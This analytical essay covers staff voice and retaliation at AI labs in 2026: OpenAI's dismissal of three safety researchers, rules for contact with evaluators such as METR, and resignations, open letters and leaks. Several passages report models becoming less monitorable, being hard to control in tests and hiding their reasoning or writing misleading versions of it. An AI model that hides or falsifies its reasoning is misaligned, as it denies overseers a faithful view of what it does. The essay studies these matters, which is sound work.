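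*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

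METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyze the logs of the break-in, and Korbak said the two of them talked on OpenAI's own Slack as well as on Signal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss monitorability with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied being the source and said the article had undermined their work on monitorability. The table lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them and what the company has said since.

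| | Reason given, by their account | Their reply | OpenAI's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a basic security practice | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Among other things, he used disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The same |
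| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI's research leaders wrote on October 9 that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to the text in Financial Express. They insisted that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations but gave no specifics.

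### What is agreed, disputed and undisclosed

Both sides agree that the three raised concerns and spoke to people outside the company, and that some of them used Signal. Both also say they want models to stay monitorable and outside assessors to keep working with OpenAI.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about the rules and about what the researchers shared. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear. The researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still writing its policies during it. Both could be right if OpenAI had a clear rule about confidential designs but none about which app to use with METR's contractor. All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with outsiders.

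OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved or what the further breach was. The researchers told the Wall Street Journal that they never received a written explanation. According to Korbak and colleagues, there were also rumors that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but OpenAI never raised this with them. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI punished anyone else who used Signal in the same way.

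The motive is still unclear. Balesni first wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. He sounded less sure after the Wall Street Journal's report. Part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation at the end of an exhausting summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

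Some facts make his first explanation plausible. Korbak had argued inside the company that METR needed more access, while the vice president of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. The reasons the three heard are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public comments, especially in Wang's case. Other facts make it less plausible. OpenAI was investigating a real leak. It had also tolerated considerable criticism, including a September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a letter calling for slower AI development, but hundreds of her OpenAI colleagues had too, so signing it can't by itself explain her dismissal.

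All three were vocal about safety, but this is weaker evidence of the company's motive than it looks. People who work with outside evaluators are mostly safety researchers, so a search for leaks to evaluators will mostly find safety researchers, whatever the motive. The search will also find minor violations. If 30% of a lab's researchers break its rules by using disappearing messages with colleagues elsewhere, investigators who check ten researchers' phones should expect to find three violations, even if none of their owners leaked anything.

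The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened, since OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, after METR had hired Greenblatt. But Mowshowitz reported in his review of OpenAI's agreements with assessors that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. A lawsuit might establish more about the motive for the dismissals, because SB 53's burden of proof would apply if a court found that a protected report had contributed to a dismissal. Messages to Greenblatt would not count as protected reports under that law, but warnings to a manager could.

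### How an unexplained dismissal deters colleagues

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter, and nobody has published a survey. Still, the fear he describes does not depend on whether OpenAI was right.

The formula for fear and futility shows why. Someone speaks up if pB − qC − t is above zero, where p is the chance that speaking up changes anything and q is the chance of punishment. Suppose a researcher wants to tell an evaluator about a weak test, and B is 10, C is 20 and t is 0.5. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of changing anything and a 2% chance of being punished, the result is 1.1 and she speaks up.

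Then her lab dismisses a colleague without explanation. If he did something she would never do, her own risk is still 2%, but if he did what everyone does, it is 20%. She doesn't know which, so she gives each a probability of one half, and her estimate of q rises to 11%. The sum falls to −0.7 and she keeps quiet, even if the lab had an excellent reason for the dismissal.

With these numbers, she would speak again if she thought there was less than about a 31% chance that her colleague had done nothing unusual. The company therefore only has to convince her that the innocent explanation of his conduct is fairly unlikely, which is easier than proving its case.

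Employers have real reasons not to explain a dismissal. Describing a leaked design can confirm that the leak was accurate, and a public accusation can harm someone's career and lead to a lawsuit. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons it can't share, though he expects the dismissals to chill speech anyway. He also points out that explaining can backfire. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak and, by his account, told him exactly which action led to it. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In Mowshowitz's view, that specific reason made OpenAI look worse. This kind of result gives companies an incentive to be vague about later dismissals.

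The nuclear industry has faced this problem for longer. In 2005 guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned plant operators that even a legitimate penalty can discourage others from raising concerns, and advised them to plan for that effect beforehand.

OpenAI could offer to publish its reasons if the person agrees. With her consent, privacy would no longer be a reason for silence, and the company would have to withhold only what would endanger security. If she refuses, colleagues learn something from that too, though she may have good reasons for refusing.

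### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic published such a rule two weeks after the dismissals. Its staff may be as open with METR as with a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

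A researcher can remember that rule and apply it during a conversation. It would not have settled every dispute at OpenAI, because OpenAI feared that information about architecture had leaked. The exception also has a drawback, since whether a model's reasoning stays readable depends on its architecture. A lab could let a few named employees discuss such questions with a few named evaluators and record that it has done so.

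Anthropic's staff also have to know which evaluator they are talking to. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A researcher who is used to speaking freely with METR could easily tell SecureBio more than she should.

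METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would go further than OpenAI's terms with Apollo. The risk of such interviews seems manageable when the company has already vetted the outsider. For example, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

A usable rule would fit on one page and answer these questions:

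| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| Whom can I talk to? | Anyone on this list of evaluators, with their tier |
| What can't I share? | Customer data, legal advice, model weights and unpublished designs |
| Which tools can I use? | The company's Slack or one approved encrypted app |
| Who decides unclear cases? | A named officer, within one working day |
| What if the officer was wrong? | Nobody punishes a person for following written advice |
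| What if I have already made a mistake? | Report it within two days, and the company will treat it as a mistake |

The fifth answer would have helped most in October. Balesni says he had permission to speak with Greenblatt, and a written record of what that permission covered would have either protected him or shown that he exceeded it.

Disappearing messages need a separate rule because they protect secrets if someone steals a phone but also destroy evidence that could clear an employee. The approved app could instead send an encrypted copy to someone outside management, such as the secretary of the board's safety committee, who would open it only for a formal investigation. Staff would then not need to fear that their manager was reading their messages.

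Labs should also limit searches of personal phones. A phone may hold messages from colleagues who raised concerns in confidence, or from the owner's lawyer. California law generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, but makes an exception for content they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. In such an investigation, a lab could have an outside examiner read only the conversations in question and report only what is relevant to the allegation.

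### Independent review and graded penalties

Even with good rules, the company must judge whether someone broke them. For safety staff, an independent reviewer could check that judgment before a dismissal becomes final. To guard against further leaks, the company would immediately cut off the person's access and suspend her on full pay. The reviewer would then have ten working days to read the evidence, hear her side, and find out how the company had treated others who did the same thing.

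Nuclear power again offers a precedent. In 1996 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had mistreated employees who raised safety concerns. It ordered the owner to bring in an independent third party to oversee how the plant handled such concerns. Millstone also set up a board of executives to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation. Executives are a weaker safeguard than outsiders, but they can at least stop a manager from punishing an employee over a grudge.

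The reviewer should meet the standard that Anthropic sets for its evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. She also needs a way to tell colleagues her conclusions without revealing secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

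A reviewer's statement on a dismissal could be just as short: "I have seen the evidence. It supports the reason the company gave her. Her safety concerns did not contribute, and others who did the same received the same penalty." The reviewer leaves out anything she can't say, and readers will notice the omission.

One objection is that people who expect to lose their jobs for poor work could raise a safety concern to gain protection. The reviewer can guard against this by judging whether the evidence supports the dismissal, not whether the person has ever complained. Reviews also cost money, though a lab that rarely dismisses safety staff would rarely have to pay for one. Lawyers may also dislike having another person read a file that could end up in court.

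A published scale of graded penalties would also let colleagues see what counts as a good-faith mistake. OpenAI's research leaders promised to be extremely forgiving of such mistakes, but colleagues can't tell from that promise which ones qualify.

| What someone did | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| Used an unapproved app but shared nothing restricted | A reminder |
| Shared restricted material with an approved evaluator by mistake | A written warning and three months without outside contact |
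| Shared restricted material after a written refusal, or lied to investigators | Dismissal, after review |

If a lab dismisses people only for the third kind of conduct, staff can infer that anyone dismissed did something serious, even if they never hear the details. Someone who uses an unapproved app can tell that she won't be dismissed for it. A lab would lose this benefit the first time it skipped a step without saying why, so the reviewer should report each year how many cases fell into each row.

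The scale has to account for potential damage as well as intent. One careless message about an unreleased design could do more damage than a deliberate leak of a sales plan, and a lab may reasonably decide never to trust the sender with such material again. It can move her to other work before it considers dismissing her.

An institute of 25 people can use the same one-page rule, but it can't find an independent reviewer among its own staff. It could ask the outside person who receives reports for it and other institutes to review dismissals too. She should not review the dismissal of anyone whose original report she handled, because she would be judging the consequences of her own advice.

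## Reading resignations, open letters and leaks

Rules against retaliation make it safer to speak up inside an organization. Someone who still thinks speaking up is too risky, or who has spoken up and lost the argument, can resign, sign an open letter or talk to a reporter. AI researchers did all of these in 2026. Leaders and outsiders then had to work out what they could infer from this about candor inside the labs.

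### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when they think an organization is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. They are more likely to leave if they have somewhere good to go, and more likely to protest if they think it will work. Loyalty to the organization delays their exit, which gives them more time to try to change it.

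When leaving is easy, internal criticism can weaken, because the people who care most about quality often leave first. Hirschman began with the Nigerian railway, which kept losing freight to trucks without improving. Its managers could rely on public money, so lost revenue didn't alarm them, and the customers who would have complained most had already switched to trucks. Yudkowsky's "evaporative cooling" applies a similar idea to beliefs.

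Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. Twenty of them each have a 15% chance of objecting to a weak safety test, and the other 80 each have a 1% chance. The lab can expect 3.8 objections. If 18 of the 20 leave and the lab replaces them with people who each have a 1% chance of objecting, it can expect 1.3 objections, a drop of about two thirds after replacing only 18% of its researchers.

A threat to leave can make voice stronger, but only if leaders believe both that the person might go and that they can prevent it. Suppose that losing a researcher costs a lab R, giving her what she asks for costs K, and refusing makes her more likely to leave by d. On money alone, the lab should give way if

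dR > K

If losing a researcher would cost the lab $20 million and she wants a delay that would cost $10 million, the risk of losing her outweighs the cost of the delay only if refusing makes her more than 50 percentage points more likely to leave. Refusing has no effect on that likelihood if she would never leave or has already decided to. Ten researchers who want the same delay have more power together. If refusing makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the lab's expected loss is $40 million.

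A researcher who leaves a lab still has to live with whatever it builds, unlike a customer who escapes a railway's delays by no longer using it. Hirschman recognized that people in the researcher's position have reason to leave in protest and keep fighting from outside. He also came to think that exit could encourage voice. His 1993 essay on the fall of East Germany describes how mass emigration in 1989 led many of those who stayed to protest.

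### Scarce researchers with equity

The best AI researchers are scarce enough that a threat to leave is credible. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that pay packages for the most elite researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers.

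These researchers can also leave easily, since a rival will usually hire them. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. When people like him move, the lab with the worse reputation loses staff who might have pushed it to improve.

Equity can keep people at a lab until it vests and then give them the money to leave. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers had resigned over safety only after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. So a resignation date is a poor guide to when someone's doubts began. If many people leave just after a vesting date or a large share sale, the lab shouldn't assume that safety has suddenly got worse.

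Coxon said he had given up his Anthropic equity and so no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, though he criticized both companies.

### Sharma, Coxon and Robinson

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February. In a public note quoted by The New Indian Express, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also mentioned pressure, inside organizations and across society, to set aside what matters most. In the quoted passages, he doesn't name a decision he opposed or anyone he had told, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic ignored a warning from him.

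Coxon was more specific when he resigned on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained, he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the labs were under, though he didn't call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

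His colleagues' reaction revealed more than the resignation did. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to others, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Another research lead, Samuel Marks, said more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

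Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets. A Wall Street Journal profile, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei agreed with him more than he disagreed, and that some AI boosters saw the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that favor the biggest companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. Their help may explain why so many people saw it, but it doesn't affect whether he was right.

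David Robinson explained his departure from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He objected to the company's habit of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

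Robinson said he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were so busy developing and testing systems that they had little time for it, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian summary of a Business Insider report. In the earlier formula for speaking up, his obstacle was t, the time it takes, more than the fear of punishment. The month before, he had written publicly that he didn't know "whether we are changing fast enough", as Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reported. OpenAI responded to his essay by saying that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

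Some people keep some influence after they leave. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which began to receive employee-like access to Anthropic less than two months later. A lab that hosts evaluators may therefore still hear from former employees, who now have a right to publish.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28 with 1,134 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of that day's signatory list, lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the total reached 1,224 by July 29 and later 1,386. The Straits Times reported that the three also said nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed.

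The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. News reports often described this as a call to slow down, but Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that it meant preparing to slow down later, not changing the pace now. People could therefore sign the letter even if they disagreed about the present danger.

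The letter is weak evidence of conflict between staff and leaders. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and two of his co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing it was much less risky than attacking an employer's decision. Still, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers online.

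The letter may have affected staff more than it affected Washington. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A survey can show a director that a third of her staff are worried, but a public list of names also shows each worried employee that others share the concern. Google and OpenAI employees had the same aim earlier in 2026 when they wrote, in a letter about military AI, that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

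Some staff want a lasting organization as well as letters. On September 10, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who were staying to ask how they could use their leverage. This is close to Hirschman's view of voice, since ten people acting together can put pressure on a company that none of them could alone. Nobody has reported how many members the coalition has or whether any company negotiates with it.

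### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were hard to control in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some people wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

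Mills's sources described active debate, so the labs' staff were evidently discussing the danger at work. But several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared they would put profits first. That conflicts with Marks's remark that the most senior staff worry most. Both could be true if the executives who decide on releases are less worried than senior researchers, or if they worry but see no way to stop without losing to a competitor.

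Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed out that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Six days after the article, Amodei announced the pause in Anthropic's release of new advanced models. The article can't have started the debate it described, and it is not known whether the article hastened the decision to pause.

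### Telling the explanations apart

A resignation, letter or leak can mean that internal channels failed, that leaders heard the staff and disagreed, or that the organization accepts public protest as a normal way to argue. A lab's own records could help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channels failed | Leaders first learned of the concern from the press, or the person had raised it and got no answer | A dated, reasoned answer from someone who could act |
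| Staff were heard but lost the argument | The objection and the reply are on file, and the critic can explain why leaders disagreed | The decision-maker never saw the objection, or saw a softened version |
| Public protest is accepted | Leaders knew it was coming, and critics kept their jobs and prospects | Critics hid their names out of fear, or were penalized |

"Pacing the Frontier" is the best example of accepted protest, because leaders helped write and signed it. But it is a weak test of how much protest a company will accept. A letter opposing a particular release or a deal that the chief executive supports would be a better test.

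Coxon's case is harder to classify. Amodei's sympathy and the messages among colleagues suggest that the worry was familiar inside Anthropic. But there is no public record of Coxon taking his objection to the company's leaders, so he may not have tried the internal channels. A former OpenAI colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who was not known for being especially vocal about safety. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic had let him move to safety research a week before he left, so he had some influence over his own work. But no manager could have given him the change he wanted, which was for the whole industry to change course.

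Robinson's account fits a failure of internal channels better, even if nobody silenced him. A company can invite objections every day and still give people no time to develop them. OpenAI could check whether this happened by asking how many hours his team spent in his last year on anything other than the next release. For Sharma, the public evidence doesn't favor any explanation.

A lab can also check whether it tolerates protest by comparing the later careers of staff who signed a letter with those of colleagues in similar jobs and at similar levels who didn't. Suppose 300 staff signed by name, and 10% of the comparison group are promoted within a year. About 30 of the signatories should be promoted too. If fewer than 20 are, chance is an unlikely explanation. The lab should not try to identify anonymous signatories.

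### When staff pressure seems to work

The clearest success came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly every employee signed a letter demanding his return, and he was back within days. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) contrasted this with a March 2023 letter in which prominent researchers asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, which never happened. The OpenAI staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, so the board could see that it might lose the company if it refused. The employees also had a financial stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. Their success shows what staff can do when their convictions and financial interests align, but they may have less power when safety would cost them money.

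Evidence from 2026 is less clear. Curi reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also said they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent auditing in California.

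OpenAI disputes that staff drive its policy. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately depend on how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, that executives were responding to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. All three explanations predict the same change in policy. Drafts of OpenAI's position on the California bill might help distinguish between them, if the drafts show what executives planned before staff objected and which argument executives were considering when they changed course.

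Researchers' influence can also hurt the company. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### How far vocal researchers represent the staff

Curi described the researchers who challenge executives as a "small cadre", so leaders may reasonably ask whether those researchers speak for anyone else. Wang guessed that the 1,386 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 employees, but the total depends on how many people at Google and Meta count as working on frontier AI.

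People who didn't sign the letter may agree with it but fear the consequences, dislike open letters, or not have seen this one. Mills's sources tell us even less about the average employee. If all of them worked at Anthropic, they would make up about half a percent of its staff in September, and she presumably sought out people with something to say.

Leaders who want to know what their staff think should poll a random sample anonymously. Answers from 200 people would give the share who agree with a statement to within about seven percentage points, if nearly everyone sampled replies. The poll should ask about a specific decision, such as whether to release a certain model this month, because people who share a general fear of AI can disagree about what to do next.

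A dissenter can be right even if most colleagues don't share their view. If one tester has seen a model hide its reasoning, it makes no difference that 5,000 colleagues haven't. Leaders should use polls to judge morale or support for a strategy, but they should investigate a factual claim however few people make it.

### After someone leaves

An organization should learn what it can from every departure, including the quiet ones. The exit interviewer should be outside the departing employee's management line and have no say over severance, equity or references, since people won't speak freely to someone who controls those. The interviewer can ask when the person first had a concern, whom they told, what answer they got and what would have persuaded them to stay.

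One exit interview isn't enough. In a 1985 study by J. L. Zarandona and M. A. Camuso, 38% of departing employees cited pay and benefits in the exit interview, and 4% blamed their supervisors. When the researchers asked again 18 months later, 12% cited pay and benefits and 24% blamed supervisors. The interviewer should therefore call back after a year, when people depend less on their old boss's goodwill. Some may also have changed their view of the past by then, so the interviewer should compare both answers with the records.

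Next, she checks whether anyone had raised the same concern before. She can search the log of objections, the minutes of release meetings and, with the leaver's permission, any report they filed. She should not search private messages. If she finds the concern, she checks how far up the organization it went and whether a decision-maker answered it.

Suppose 40 researchers leave a lab in a year, and 12 of them had a serious safety concern. Five told nobody, four told a manager who took it no further, and three got a reasoned answer from the person responsible. The internal channels failed nine of the 12, or about 23% of everyone who left. If an anonymous survey finds that 22% of the 2,000 researchers who stayed also have an unanswered concern, such concerns probably don't explain who leaves. But the lab then still employs about 440 people with unanswered concerns, which is a far bigger problem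 than the nine resignations.

If the departure was public, the remaining staff need a written answer, ideally within a few days. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic at first gave no public response, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Hubinger partly responded in a personal post, where he said which of Coxon's claims he accepted, defended the company's effort and admitted what it lacked. A company can do the same in its answer, and explain what it has decided and what evidence would change that decision. It should also state whether staff may discuss the matter in public, and avoid speculating about the departing employee's motives.

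When a safety concern leaks, the company should address the concern before it starts looking for the source. If a newspaper reports that employees consider a model unsafe, the head of safety can tell staff within a day which tests the model has failed and who will decide on its release. Another team can investigate whether someone revealed a secret. If the first message to staff is about the hunt for the leaker, those who share the concern will be less willing to admit it.

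A small institute may have only one or two departures a year. That is too few for statistics, and everyone will know whose interview a summary describes. The outside person who receives the institute's reports can conduct the interviews and wait until she has several from different institutes before describing common problems. If a leaver raises an urgent safety concern, she should agree on the wording with them and then pass it on at once.
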